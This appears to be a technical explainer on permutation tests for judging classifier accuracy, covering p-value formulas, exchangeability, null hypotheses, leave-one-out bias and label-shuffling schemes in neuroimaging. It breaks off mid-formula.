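# Permutation tests for machine-learning models: what their null distributions mean and where they mislead

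## How a permutation test judges a classifier

A permutation test is a significance test that compares a result with the results the same analysis gives when part of the data is randomly shuffled. In machine learning, researchers usually shuffle the labels, and the result is usually the accuracy of a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort new cases into classes. The test is popular in neuroimaging and genetics, where datasets are small and high accuracy can easily be due to chance.

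Suppose a classifier trained on 40 brain scans, 20 from patients and 20 from healthy volunteers, sorts 26 of them correctly. That is 65%, against the 50% expected from guessing. If the predictions were independent fair coin tosses, 26 or more would be correct about 4% of the time, just under the conventional 5% threshold for significance. But under the usual way of scoring a classifier, its predictions are not independent. A permutation test instead measures how this classifier scores on these scans when the labels are shuffled at random.

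### Labels, features and scores

The label of a scan is the group it came from, patient or healthy. Its features are the numbers the classifier uses, such as the thickness of the cortex at thousands of points. A training algorithm searches for a rule that predicts labels from features. The rule's accuracy on its own training scans is of little use, because with many more features than scans some rule will fit almost any set of labels. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017) point out in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* that with enough features this accuracy can reach 100% for the real labels and for every shuffled version of them.

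So researchers hold some data back for testing. In cross-validation, they split the data into parts called folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and average the results after each fold has been left out once. With ten folds of four scans each, the classifier trains on 36 scans and predicts the other four, and this repeats until every scan has a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. In *Factors Influencing the Statistical Power of Complex Data Analysis Protocols*, a study of gene signatures in cancer, Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues (2009) repeat the cross-validation about 100 times with different splits and average again, which removes most of the variation due to any single split.

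Cross-validation doesn't give a reliable margin of error, though. Any two of the ten training sets share 32 of their 36 scans, so the ten fold scores are not independent, and their spread tends to understate the uncertainty. Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, gave this as one of their reasons for using permutation tests.

The chance level is the accuracy to expect from a model that has learned nothing, which is 50% for two equally common classes. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that labels and features are independent, so that a scan holds no information about which group its owner belongs to. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as good as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% probability that the classifier has learned nothing, but that probability also depends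 on how likely the null hypothesis was to begin with.

### The procedure

1. Run the whole pipeline on the real labels and record the score. The pipeline is every step that leads to the score, including preprocessing, feature selection and tuning.
2. Shuffle the labels. In the example, deal the same 20 "patient" and 20 "healthy" labels back out to the 40 scans at random, and leave the features alone.
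3. Run the pipeline again from the start on the shuffled labels and record that score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Call the number of repeats B.
5. Count the shuffled runs that scored at least as well as the real one, ties included. Call that number b. Then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

The B shuffled scores estimate the null distribution, the spread of results to expect when the null hypothesis holds. Shuffling breaks any link between scans and diagnoses but leaves the scans, the number of features, the class sizes and the classifier unchanged, so the shuffled scores reflect any accuracy the pipeline can get by fitting noise. The comparison is fair if, under the null hypothesis, every reshuffling was as likely as the actual labelling, a property called exchangeability.

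Suppose the researcher runs 999 shuffles and 23 of them reach 65% or more. Then p = 24/1000 = 0.024, which is significant at the usual 5% level. A different 999 shuffles would give a slightly different p, typically between 0.015 and 0.035. The count includes shuffles that score exactly 65%, and leaving them out would make p too small. There can be many such ties, because with 40 scans and one round of cross-validation, accuracy moves in steps of 2.5 percentage points.

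The smallest p-value this formula can give is 1/(B + 1), which occurs when no shuffled run matches or beats the real score. That minimum is 0.001 with 999 shuffles, 0.01 with 99, and 0.05 with 19.

### Why the formula adds 1

The more obvious p-value is b/B, the share of shuffled runs that do at least as well as the real one. Phipson and Smyth (2010) objected to it in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, when many textbooks recommended it and much genomics software computed it. A test that tried every possible labelling would include the real one, which ties with itself, so p could never be zero. Trying fewer labellings should not make zero possible.

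The 1 is added because, if the null hypothesis is true, the real labelling is just one more random labelling. Its score is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 scores, the real one and the B shuffled ones. If b shuffled scores are above the real score, it ranks in position b + 1, and the probability of ranking that high or higher by luck is (b + 1)/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this formula is exact when the shuffles are all distinct, and notes that using it amounts to counting the original labelling as one of the shuffles.

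Using b/B as the p-value produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, the test reports an effect whenever b is 0 or 1, which happens 2 times in 21 when there is no real effect. That is a false-positive rate of 9.5%, nearly double the intended 5%. With 1,000 shuffles the rate is 5.1%, which is no concern for a single classifier but becomes a problem across thousands of tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes, none with any real effect, and 1,000 shuffles for each. About 30 of the genes will get a p-value of exactly zero. Corrections for multiple testing can't remove these false positives, because such corrections multiply the p-value and the result is still zero.

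Very few shuffles cause the same problem on a small scale. Mukherjee, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating Dataset Size Requirements for Classifying DNA Microarray Data*, illustrate their permutation test with a fictitious classifier that errs on 10% of cases, next to ten classifiers trained on shuffled labels that err on between 20.5% and 49.9%. They report p = 0 and call the result significant. The added 1 gives 1/11, or about 0.09, which is not significant at 5%, and with ten shuffles nothing could be. (Their procedure for real data called for more than 2,500 shuffled runs, so the slip touches only the illustration.)

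The shuffles are usually random and can repeat, in which case (1 + b)/(B + 1) gives a slightly larger p-value than the exact one. For two groups of five and 100 shuffles, none of which match the real score, Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact p-value of 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099. They also note that a test with a small B is still valid and only loses power, the ability to detect a real effect.

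### Eight cups and eight scans

The amount of data limits how small p can be, as does the number of shuffles. The classic example is also the origin of the method. Fisher (1956), *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a reprint of a 1935 chapter, describes a lady who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. The experimenter gives her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and she has to say which are which. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so if she has no such ability, she gets everything right with probability 1/70, the smallest p this experiment can give. There are 16 ways to get one cup of each kind wrong, so the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 17/70, or 24%. Fisher would not count that result as evidence.

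If we replace the cups with eight brain scans, four from patients and four from healthy people, there are again 70 possible labellings, so p cannot fall below 1/70, about 0.014, however accurate the classifier is. More shuffles don't lower this limit, because the real labelling will turn up about 14 times among 999 random shuffles and count as a tie each time.

For most classifiers, the smallest possible p is twice as high, at 2/70 or about 0.029. If the names of the two classes are swapped throughout and the folds stay the same, a classifier that treats both classes alike learns the mirror-image rule and gets exactly the same score, so the real labelling always ties with its mirror image. Phipson and Smyth describe the same effect for two-sided comparisons of equal groups. With three scans per class there are only 20 labellings, so the smallest possible p is 0.05, or 0.10 with the mirror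 image, and a study of that size is close to pointless at the 5% level. Fisher made the same complaint about using six cups in his tea-tasting experiment. Twenty scans per class allow about 138 billion labellings, and from that size up only the number of shuffles limits how small p can be.

The lady gives her answers once, and the statistician can compare them with all 70 arrangements on paper. A classifier, however, learns from the labels, so it must be retrained for each new labelling, and the computation grows with the number of labellings.

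### From the 1930s to machine learning

In 1937, E. J. G. Pitman also published significance tests free of distributional assumptions. According to Hemerik (2023), in *On the term “randomization test”*, the phrase "randomization test" first appeared in print that year, and "permutation test" followed in 1952. The newer name caught on partly because some statisticians thought "randomization test" tied the method too closely to randomised experiments. The distinction matters because Fisher's guarantee came from physically randomising the order of the cups. When researchers only observe the groups, such as people with and without Alzheimer's disease, the test's validity depends on an assumption about how the data arose, which they need to justify.

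Hemerik adds that the calculations were often impractical before modern computers. The early tests went through every allowed rearrangement. Phipson and Smyth credit Dwass in 1957 with the idea of taking only a random sample of them, which makes the test usable for classifiers.

Geneticists were the first to use permutation tests on classifiers. They had begun to train classifiers on data from microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, and wanted to know whether a pattern that seemed to separate two kinds of tumour was real. Rosenblatt and colleagues list examples from 1999 onwards, with a cluster between 2002 and 2004 that includes work by Mukherjee and colleagues.

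Golland and Fischl brought the test to classifiers of brain images in 2003. They measured the thickness of the cortex in 50 people with dementia of the Alzheimer type and 50 healthy people of matched age, and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. For each setting they ran 10,000 shuffles with 1,000 cross-validation splits in each, which comes to ten million rounds of training. Accuracy levelled off at 71% with about 40 training scans. They then held the training set at 40 and changed the number of test scans:

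| Test scans in each split | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 0.17 |
| 20 | 71% | 0.05 |
| 40 | 71% | 0.007 |

The classifier barely changed from row to row, but a classifier with shuffled labels can reach 70% by luck fairly often on ten scans and hardly ever on forty. In a second experiment, on scans of one person looking at faces and houses, six test scans were enough for p < 0.05 because the two kinds of scan were so different that accuracy reached 93%. A small p-value can therefore come from a large difference between the classes or from a modest difference and more data. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the p-value alone, so papers need to report the accuracy with it.

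In *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, published in a machine-learning journal, Ojala and Garriga (2010) noted that computational biologists already used label shuffling extensively. They added a second kind of test, which shuffles the features within each class.

### Why small samples with many features made it popular

All of these early users had far more features than samples. A classical test such as the t-test compares one measurement at a time and assumes normally distributed data. Running it separately on every point of the cortex ignores how the points vary together, and reducing the scan to one number, such as the volume of the hippocampus, discards most of the detail. A classifier can use all the measurements at once, but it is then unclear how much of its accuracy comes from overfitting. Golland and Fischl found the bounds from learning theory useless with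 so many features, and the error bars from cross-validation unreliable. A permutation test needs neither, because the runs on shuffled labels have the same surplus of features and overfit in the same way.

As Golland and Fischl say, a permutation test supports a weaker conclusion than a bound from learning theory. Such a bound, where one is available, limits how far the accuracy on new patients can fall below the accuracy in the study. A permutation test assumes that the sample represents the population, and it supports only the claim that the study's accuracy would be unusual if labels and features were unrelated.

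### Two ways to go wrong

The result can be significant without the claimed effect, because scans can carry information about their labels for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as a different scanner for each group. Fisher gave a similar example, in which the experimenter sweetens all the milk-first cups and none of the others. A lady who could not taste whether the milk was poured first would then sort the cups by sweetness, and her chance of a perfect score would be 35 in 70 instead of 1 in 70.

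A real effect can also fail to reach significance because the sample is too small or the score too crude. An earlier, highly cited analysis had found a statistically significant signal in only two of seven datasets on cancer outcomes. Aliferis and colleagues reanalyzed the same datasets with a different classifier, a finer-grained score than accuracy, repeated cross-validation and 400 shuffles per dataset, and found a significant signal in six. They attribute part of the difference to the earlier analysis having tested a narrower null hypothesis.

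## What the mathematics guarantees

The p-value formula treats the real labelling as one more random labelling. Under that assumption, the rest of the proof is a counting argument that works for any classifier and any score.

### Exchangeability

For the 40 scans in the earlier example, exchangeability means that, given the scans, all 138 billion ways of assigning the labels were equally likely.

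This follows from the null hypothesis when people enter the study separately and their diagnoses are unrelated to their scans, or when an experimenter assigns the labels at random, as Fisher did with his cups. It fails when cases are grouped. Suppose the 40 scans come from 20 people, each scanned twice. Two scans of one person always share a diagnosis, so most of the 138 billion labellings could never have occurred, and shuffling scan by scan compares the real labelling with impossible ones. Researchers then need a restricted permutation, which here means shuffling diagnoses between people and giving both of a person's scans the same label.

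Permutation tests assume exchangeability. Hebart's *Statistics for MVPA*, a set of teaching slides on decoding from the US National Institute of Mental Health, counts it as a common misunderstanding that these tests are free of assumptions. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, since the cases may share an influence, such as a miscalibrated scanner that shifts all 40 scans, as long as it affects them all equally.

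### The proof

The eight scans, four of them from patients, can be labelled in 70 ways. Suppose we keep the scans fixed, run the pipeline on each labelling, and rank the 70 scores from best to worst. Each labelling's p-value is the share of the 70 that score at least as well as it does. The best labelling has a p-value of at least 1/70, the second at least 2/70, the third at least 3/70 (0.043), and the fourth at least 4/70 (0.057), which is above the 5% threshold. So at most three of the 70 labellings can be significant, whatever the scans or the classifier. If the labels are unrelated to the scans, each labelling was equally likely to be the real one, so the probability of a significant result is at most 3/70, or 4.3%.

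The general argument is the same. Suppose there are M labellings, and K of them have a p-value of α or less. All K score at least as well as the lowest-scoring of them, so that labelling's p-value is at least K/M. Its p-value is also at most α, so K/M ≤ α. Under the null hypothesis, K/M is the probability that the real labelling is one of the K, so the false-positive rate is at most α. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024), a review for economists, credits the general theorem to Wassily Hoeffding in 1952.

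The false-positive rate is often a little below α. In the example it is at most 4.3%, and if every labelling ties with its mirror image, only two labellings can be significant and the rate drops to 2.9%. To correct this, Hoeffding proposed rejecting with a suitable probability when the score falls exactly on the boundary. That makes the rate exactly 5%, but two researchers with the same data and the same shuffles can then reach different conclusions, which *Exact testing with random permutations* identifies as the drawback.

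Running all 138 billion labellings is impractical, but the same counting argument works for the real labelling and 999 random shuffles. Under the null hypothesis, each of these 1,000 labellings was equally likely to be the real one. At most 50 of them can have a p-value of 0.05 or less, so the false-positive rate is again at most 5%, no matter how small a fraction of all labellings the shuffles cover.

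Hemerik and Goeman point out in *Exact testing with random permutations* that the score often has no single null distribution, although many writers treat the shuffled scores as draws from one. The null hypothesis doesn't specify what the scans look like, so the shuffled scores show only how this pipeline behaves on these particular scans. Pahikkala, Movahedi and colleagues (2021), in *A Link between Coding Theory and Cross-Validation with Applications*, give a small example with 30 cases, 15 in each class, and one feature. The learner decides only which class high values of the feature indicate, yet the null distribution of its cross-validated errors is far from the bell shape that a fixed rule would give. Researchers therefore have to recompute the null distribution for every algorithm and every dataset.

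### Any score, if every shuffle gets the same treatment

The proof does not require the score to be a good estimate of anything, so the false-positive rate is at most 5% even if the score is biased, badly overfitted, or irrelevant to the researcher's question.

Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016), in *The Classification Permutation Test*, train a classifier to tell treated from untreated cases, as a check on claims that a treatment was as good as randomly assigned. They even use accuracy on the training data as their score. In one example, a court had spread 1,003 drug defendants over nine judges' calendars. A logistic regression with all pairwise interactions has 206 coefficients here, and the standard likelihood-ratio test for one calendar gave p = 0.007, which looks like evidence against random assignment. But when the researchers shuffled the assignments, making them random, that test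 still rejected random assignment in 36% of runs. The permutation test refits the regression after every shuffle, so the shuffled runs overfit as well, and it gave p = 0.24.

Validity in this sense is easy to achieve, but it doesn't guarantee power. If a classifier fits every labelling perfectly, the test always gives p = 1, so it is valid but can never detect a real association.

The proof requires that the same fixed procedure compute the score for every labelling. If a researcher uses the real labels to pick the 50 most promising features, then shuffles the labels and repeats only the training step, the features have been chosen to suit the real labels but not the shuffled ones. The real labelling is then no longer exchangeable with the others, and the p-value is too small.

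Conditional inference trees are decision trees that run a permutation test on each candidate feature before splitting the data on one of them. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (Milletich, Downes and colleagues, 2026) proves that the p-values at a given split are valid if the labels at that split had no influence on which features are tested or on the number of shuffles. But as a tree grows, the labels affect which cases reach each split, and an early-stopping rule makes the number of shuffles depend on them too. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the finished tree or the p-values of the features it selected.

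### Leaving out some of the shuffles

Researchers sometimes want to use only some of the possible labellings, perhaps to save computation or because some look unsuitable. The proof then usually requires the allowed shuffles to form a group, meaning that applying two in a row, or undoing one, always gives an allowed shuffle.

*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) uses four measurements to show how a test can fail when its permutations don't form a group. Suppose the first two measurements come from patients and the last two from healthy people, all four values come from the same distribution, and the score is the sum of the patients' values. The test allows three arrangements: the original, and two that swap the patient pair with the healthy pair, in different orders. Half the time, the patients' sum is the larger, so neither swap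 matches the original score and p = 1/3. The test therefore gives a p-value of 1/3 or less half the time, when a valid test would do so at most a third of the time.

The missing arrangement comes from doing both exchanges in succession. It swaps the two patients with each other and the two healthy people with each other, which leaves the score unchanged. With it included, the real score ties with one of the other three, so p = 2/4 half the time and the test is valid again.

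"Balanced permutations" are shuffles in which each shuffled patient group contains exactly half of the real patients. Using only these shuffles can produce p-values that are much too small, especially at strict thresholds, because they don't form a mathematical group. Their appeal is that they look as different as possible from the real labelling. Researchers make the same mistake when they discard shuffles that resemble the real labels too closely.

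Ramdas and colleagues also provide a correction that works for any set of shuffles, drawn with any probabilities. The researcher draws one extra shuffle from the set and applies its reverse before each of the others. In the four-measurement example, p is then 1/3 only one time in six. The extra draw adds some randomness to the result.

Real data are rarely exactly exchangeable, but the guarantee still holds approximately when the departure is small. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, use a measure of how far the real and resampled scores are from identically distributed to bound how far a resampling test can miss its nominal level. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model*, derive a similar bound for tests in linear regression, whose false-positive rate rises smoothly as the noise departs from exchangeability.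 These bounds are reassuring if the departure is known to be small, but researchers seldom know its size, so the bounds are hard to turn into a corrected p-value.

### Two null hypotheses

The proof concerns the null hypothesis that labels and features are independent. Readers usually have a different one in mind, that the classifier's true accuracy is at chance. *Multivariate decoding of cerebral blood flow measures*, a 2014 study of pain after surgery, describes its label shuffling as a test of whether each classifier beat the chance accuracy of 50%. *Data-Driven Discovery of Predictors of Virtual Reality Safety and Sense of Presence*, a 2020 pilot study of children with autism, treats "no association" and "not better than chance" as the same hypothesis.

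Independence implies chance accuracy, since no rule can predict the labels of new cases from unrelated features, but chance accuracy does not imply independence. Suppose a brain measurement has the same average in patients and healthy people, but three times the standard deviation in patients. If both distributions are symmetric, a randomly chosen patient has a higher value than a randomly chosen healthy person exactly half the time, so the rule "higher means ill" is useless for ranking them. The labels still depend on the measurement, though, and if both distributions are bell curves, a rule that calls people ill when they are more than about 1.6 healthy standard deviations from the average, in either direction, is right 74% of the time.

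The two hypotheses coincide in some settings. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) studies a standard linear classifier on normally distributed classes with the same covariance. Under those assumptions, the classes can differ only in their means, and the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 50% if and only if the means differ.

Outside such settings, a permutation test can reject far more than 5% of the time when the readers' hypothesis is true. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, work this out for the simplest score, the difference between two group averages. Write the two variances as V₁ and V₂ and the group sizes as m and n. In large samples:

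- the variance of the real difference is V₁/m + V₂/n
- the variance of the shuffled differences is V₁/n + V₂/m

Shuffling mixes the two groups, so each group's variance is divided by the other group's sample size. The resulting variance of the difference in means is correct only if the groups are equally large or equally variable.

If a study compares 20 patients with 80 healthy people from populations with equal averages, and the variance is 9 among patients and 1 among healthy people, the difference between the sample averages has a standard deviation of about 0.68. Shuffling the labels produces differences with a standard deviation of only about 0.40, so a two-sided permutation test at the 5% level will reject about 25% of the time. With 80 patients and 20 healthy people, the test rejects about 0.1% of the time, so it would also miss most real differences in the average. Ritzwoller and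 colleagues note that the rejection rate under equal means can approach 100% in extreme cases.

The rejection in the first case is correct for the hypothesis the test addresses, because the two groups do have different distributions. It is a false positive only if the researcher takes it to show that the averages differ. The researcher may even get the direction of the difference wrong. Chung and Romano point out that if the patients' average is slightly lower, the test will reject nearly as often, and in many of those cases the patients' average will be higher in the sample.

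Equal group sizes don't make the test valid for every score. Chung and Romano simulated two distributions with the same median but very different shapes, a narrow logistic curve and a flat distribution from −10 to 10, and used the difference in medians as the score. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejected 9.9% of the time with 5 cases in each group and 22.6% of the time with 401 in each.

They fix this by dividing the difference by an estimate of its standard error and recomputing both after every shuffle. The test remains exact when the distributions are identical, and in large samples it is also approximately right when only the medians (or means) are equal. In the simulation, this lowered the rate with 401 cases per group to 5.7%. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) extends this work, citing as one reason that practitioners misunderstand what they can conclude from their tests.

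The gap between the hypotheses is harder to close for a trained classifier. Pahikkala and colleagues describe a contrived learner for data in which each case has one feature that determines its label and another set by a coin toss. The learner counts the heads in the sample. If the count is even, it uses the first feature to predict correctly, and if the count is odd, it predicts the opposite. Its accuracy averages 50% across samples, so by that measure it has no ability to generalise. But it scores 100% in half of all samples, and in those a permutation test would strongly reject the null hypothesis.

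Nobody would build such a learner on purpose, and Pahikkala and colleagues call it an abomination, but it demonstrates a limit on what one sample can show. Although one sample can be enough to reject independence, it can never give strong evidence that a learner's average accuracy is above chance without further assumptions about the learner. The worst-case p-value for that hypothesis is 0.5, however good the score.

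### What a rejection leaves open

A rejection means that labels and features are probably related in the population the sample came from, but it doesn't show why. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov use their test to detect unwanted differences between groups. In one of their examples, an earlier study had compared Chechen villages that were bombed with villages that were not, after matching the two sets closely on each characteristic separately. A classifier could still use combinations of characteristics to tell the two sets apart, and the permutation test clearly rejected the null hypothesis. This is a problem for the earlier study because the villages differed before any comparison of outcomes. In a study of diagnosis, researchers would report the same kind of result as a discovery about the disease. We can tell which interpretation applies only from the study's design.

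A confound such as a different scanner for each group also makes the null hypothesis false, so rejecting it is correct. Shuffling all the labels breaks their link to both the scanner and the disease, so the shuffled scores don't account for the scanner's effect. According to Hebart, the test corrects for a confound only if the researcher models it accurately.

Permutation tests can have a weaker guarantee when they test one variable in a linear regression while holding others fixed. Li and colleagues prove that one family of these tests keeps the false-positive rate below twice the nominal level, or below 10% at a 5% threshold. They also construct cases that reach this limit, so the factor of two cannot be removed without extra assumptions. In their simulations at the 5% threshold, the rate stayed below 3%.

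The proof also doesn't cover performance at a new hospital, because its probabilities are over relabellings of the scans already collected. A classifier that has learned a real feature of the disease can have the same p-value as one that has learned a habit of the local radiographers, but only the first will work at other hospitals.

A rejection also does not mean that the accuracy is useful. A fixed rule that sorts 5,100 of 10,000 new scans correctly beats coin-tossing with p of about 0.02, but it is too inaccurate for clinical use.

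### When the shuffled runs average 0%

Where the shuffled scores cluster depends on how the data are split. In most studies they cluster around 50%, and readers take this for granted.

Suppose a dataset has 20 people, 10 in class A and 10 in class B, and a rule ignores the features and predicts whichever class is more common in the training data. Leave-one-out cross-validation tests the rule on each person after training it on the other 19. When the held-out person is an A, the training data contain 9 As and 10 Bs, so the rule predicts B. When the person is a B, the counts are reversed and the rule predicts A. The rule is therefore wrong all 20 times, although it would be right half the time on new people from the same population.

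Every shuffle of the labels still leaves 10 As and 10 Bs, so the rule is again wrong all 20 times, and every score in the null distribution is 0%. The real score of 0% ties with all of them, so p = 1, which is the right answer for a rule that has learned nothing.

The example appears as a puzzle, with 100 cases of each class, on aimacode, a site of textbook exercises. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* (2018) traces it to earlier work by Ron Kohavi and by Ian Witten and colleagues. Less artificial classifiers have a milder form of the same problem. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) reports random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers that consistently have an area under the ROC curve below 0.5, the value that guessing gives.

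This happens because holding out an A lowers the share of As in the training data to 9/19, while holding out a B raises it to 10/19. The 2025 version of the paper shows that the average training label and the held-out label are perfectly negatively correlated in any leave-one-out analysis. A classifier that leans slightly towards the more common class in its training data will therefore lean the wrong way each time. A rule that always predicted the rarer class would be right all 20 times without using any features.

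Keeping the classes balanced removes the problem. The 2018 paper recommends using few enough folds that each can have roughly the same class proportions as the whole dataset. Pahikkala and colleagues study the leave-pair-out method, which holds out one A and one B together and has the learner predict which is which. The training data always contain 9 of each. Swapping the labels of the held-out pair leaves the training data unchanged but makes a correct answer wrong, so under independence the expected error is exactly 50% for every learner.

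### Is there an "empirical chance level"?

Some researchers estimate the chance level from the shuffled runs. If those runs average 46%, they treat 46% as the true chance level for the analysis and compare their classifier's accuracy with it. Hebart rejects this use outright, stating in the slides that true chance in cross-validation is not biased and that establishing an empirical chance level is not the purpose of a permutation test.

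Against this stands a well-known case from outside machine learning, which Ritzwoller and colleagues review. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested the belief that basketball players have a "hot hand". They had university players take 100 shots each, and compared each player's success rate after several hits in a row with the rate after several misses in a row. They found no convincing difference. In 2018 Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that in short sequences this difference is below zero on average even if every shot is independent of the last, so a difference of zero is already slightly better than chance. Shuffling the order of a player's hits and misses reveals the bias, and Ritzwoller and colleagues treat the average of the shuffles as an estimate of it. For one player the permutation test gives p = 0.0008. (That player turns out to account for the whole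 overturned result; without him the data are too few to reject independence.)

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "chance" has two meanings here. One is the accuracy on new cases of a classifier that has learned nothing, which is 50% for two equally common classes and doesn't change with shuffling. The other, which the shuffles estimate, is the average of a particular cross-validated score when the labels are random. That average is usually close to 50%, but it is 0% in the leave-one-out example, so the slides' claim that cross-validation is unbiased can't hold for every way of splitting the data.

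This matters most when someone reports the gap between the real score and the shuffled average as an effect. Suppose a leave-one-out analysis gives 50% and the shuffled runs average 30%. The permutation test may well be validly significant, since the same bias affects both scores. But "20 points above chance" does not predict performance on new patients, because the bias may differ in size between real and shuffled labels. A classifier with strong features is less likely to default to the more common class, so the bias may lower its score by less.

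The average accuracy across shuffles does not reflect every flaw in a study. With the confounded scanner, it would stay near 50% while the score on the real labels rose to 80%, and the 30-point gap could come entirely from the scanner. An average well away from the nominal chance level is better treated as a sign of a fault in the pipeline. The researcher can look for the cause, often unbalanced folds, and fix it before interpreting the accuracy.

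## Which null distribution each way of shuffling produces

The guarantee so far applies when the researcher shuffles all the labels and reruns the whole pipeline. Published permutation tests use several other procedures, and their p-values are for different null hypotheses. Etzel and Braver (2013), in *MVPA permutation schemes*, compared some of the variants common in neuroimaging, where training classifiers on patterns of brain activity is usually called multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA). In a blog post about the paper, Etzel wrote that "we did a permutation test" is not a sufficient description, because there are many reasonable ways to set one up.

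### Shuffling only the test labels

Suppose a hospital tests a trained classifier on 20 new scans, 10 from patients and 10 from healthy people. The classifier calls 10 scans "patient" and gets 14 of the 20 right. To test this result, the researcher keeps the 20 predictions fixed, shuffles the 20 true labels and counts the matches again. The classifier isn't retrained, so a million shuffles take seconds.

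This is Fisher's tea-tasting experiment with 20 cups, with the predictions in place of the lady's answers. There are 184,756 ways to place ten patient labels on 20 scans, and 16,526 of them agree with the predictions at least 14 times, so p = 0.089. A binomial calculation, which treats each prediction as a fair coin toss, gives 0.058. That calculation is also reasonable here because errors on held-out cases are independent of each other once the training sample is fixed, a fact Ramdas and colleagues use in their own analysis. The two p-values differ because shuffling keeps the number of patients at ten, while the binomial calculation lets it vary.

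The null hypothesis is that this classifier's predictions are unrelated to the diagnoses of people like those in the test set. Rejecting it means that this one model does better than guessing on such people, though a lucky training sample may be the reason. If the test doesn't reject it, another algorithm, or the same one with more training data, might still do better. The test also remains valid when the classes are unequal. If 90% of the test scans are healthy, a classifier that always answers "healthy" scores 90%, but it also scores 90% after every shuffle, so p = 1.

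The same shortcut can give a badly wrong p-value after cross-validation. Although each scan's prediction comes from a model that never saw that scan, its label helped to train the models that made the predictions for other scans. For example, the rarer-class rule from the last section got all 20 people right under leave-one-out without using any features. If the researcher keeps its predictions and shuffles the labels, only one labelling in 184,756 matches them perfectly, so p is about 0.000005. Rerunning the cross-validation on each shuffled dataset gives 100% accuracy every time, so p = 1.

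### Shuffling only the training labels

*MVPANI*, a neuroimaging toolkit, shuffles the labels of the training scans, retrains the classifier, and scores it on test scans that keep their true labels. Its null distribution therefore consists of the scores of classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

With one fixed split into training and test scans, the proof in the last section still applies, because shuffles that move only the training labels form a group. The null hypothesis is that the training labels are unrelated to the training scans. However, the test can be weak. Suppose the data contain one feature, which puts patients and healthy people in two separate clusters, and the training set has ten of each. A classifier trained on shuffled labels will call a cluster "patient" if most of the patient labels landed in it. In about a third of shuffles this is the correct choice, and the classifier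 scores 100% on the real test labels. In another third it scores 0%, and in the rest the labels are evenly split between the clusters. So a perfect classifier gets a p-value of at least 0.33. Shuffling the test labels as well avoids this, because a classifier that separates the clusters then scores about 50%. The problem is milder with thousands of features, since a classifier trained on shuffled labels can fit many other patterns, but a strong pattern in the data will still widen the null distribution.

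The proof fails under cross-validation, because each scan has its true label when it is in the test fold and a shuffled label when it is in a training fold. No relabelling of the dataset would produce that combination, so the real run is no longer one of a set of equally likely runs. In the rarer-class example, shuffling the labels once and using the shuffled labels only for training makes the rule predict each person's shuffled label. That label matches the true one about half the time, so the worthless rule's score of 100% again looks like a one-in-184,756 event.

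Etzel thinks shuffling only the training or only the test labels may be the better choice in "cross" classification. There, the training and test sets are independent datasets, such as recordings from different days or experimental conditions, so no scan is used for both training and testing.

### Shuffling all the labels and rerunning everything

This is the standard procedure, and its null hypothesis is that labels and features are independent. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that something in these features is related to the labels and that this pipeline can detect it. The test doesn't validate any particular model, because ten-fold cross-validation trains ten models, and a hospital would usually use an eleventh, trained on all the data.

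*Prediction of post-earthquake depressive and anxiety symptoms*, a 2014 brain-imaging study, followed this procedure. In each of 1,000 shuffles, the researchers randomly assigned the participants' class labels and repeated both the feature selection and the classification. They also tested predictions of symptom severity by shuffling the symptom scores among participants and recomputing the correlation between predicted and actual scores. The proof covers this case too, because it doesn't require the labels to be categories.

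The rerun also has to include any choice that the researcher made after looking at the results. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* trained classifiers on the top 10% of features, the top 20%, and so on up to all of them, which gives ten accuracies. If the ten results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% test by luck would be about 40%. They overlap heavily, so the true figure is lower by an unknown amount. The study kept only the highest of the ten accuracies from each shuffled run and compared each real accuracy with 10,000 of these maxima. An accuracy that beats 95% of the maxima is significant after allowing for the search, however strongly the ten settings are related.

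For cross-validated accuracy, it is best to recompute the entire cross-validation on each shuffled dataset. *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* reports that this was the only valid strategy in its simulations.

### One shuffle for the dataset or one for each fold

The sleep apnea study departs from the standard recipe by drawing a new shuffle of the training labels in every fold. Etzel and Braver call this "fold-wise". In the "dataset-wise" approach, the researcher shuffles the labels once before cross-validation and uses the same shuffled labels in every fold.

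Their running example is a person who completes three scanner runs, which are separate stretches of continuous recording. In each run the person does three blocks of one task and three of another. A classifier trains on two runs to tell the tasks apart, then predicts the tasks in the third, and each run is the test set once. Run 1 is therefore in the training data twice. The dataset-wise scheme gives it the same shuffled labels both times, just as its true labels stay the same in the real analysis, whereas the fold-wise scheme shuffles its labels again for each fold.

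This matters because a chance pattern in a run that two training sets share affects both of their scores. If each fold score has variance s² and any two have correlation r, the average over k folds has variance

s² × (1 + (k − 1) r) / k

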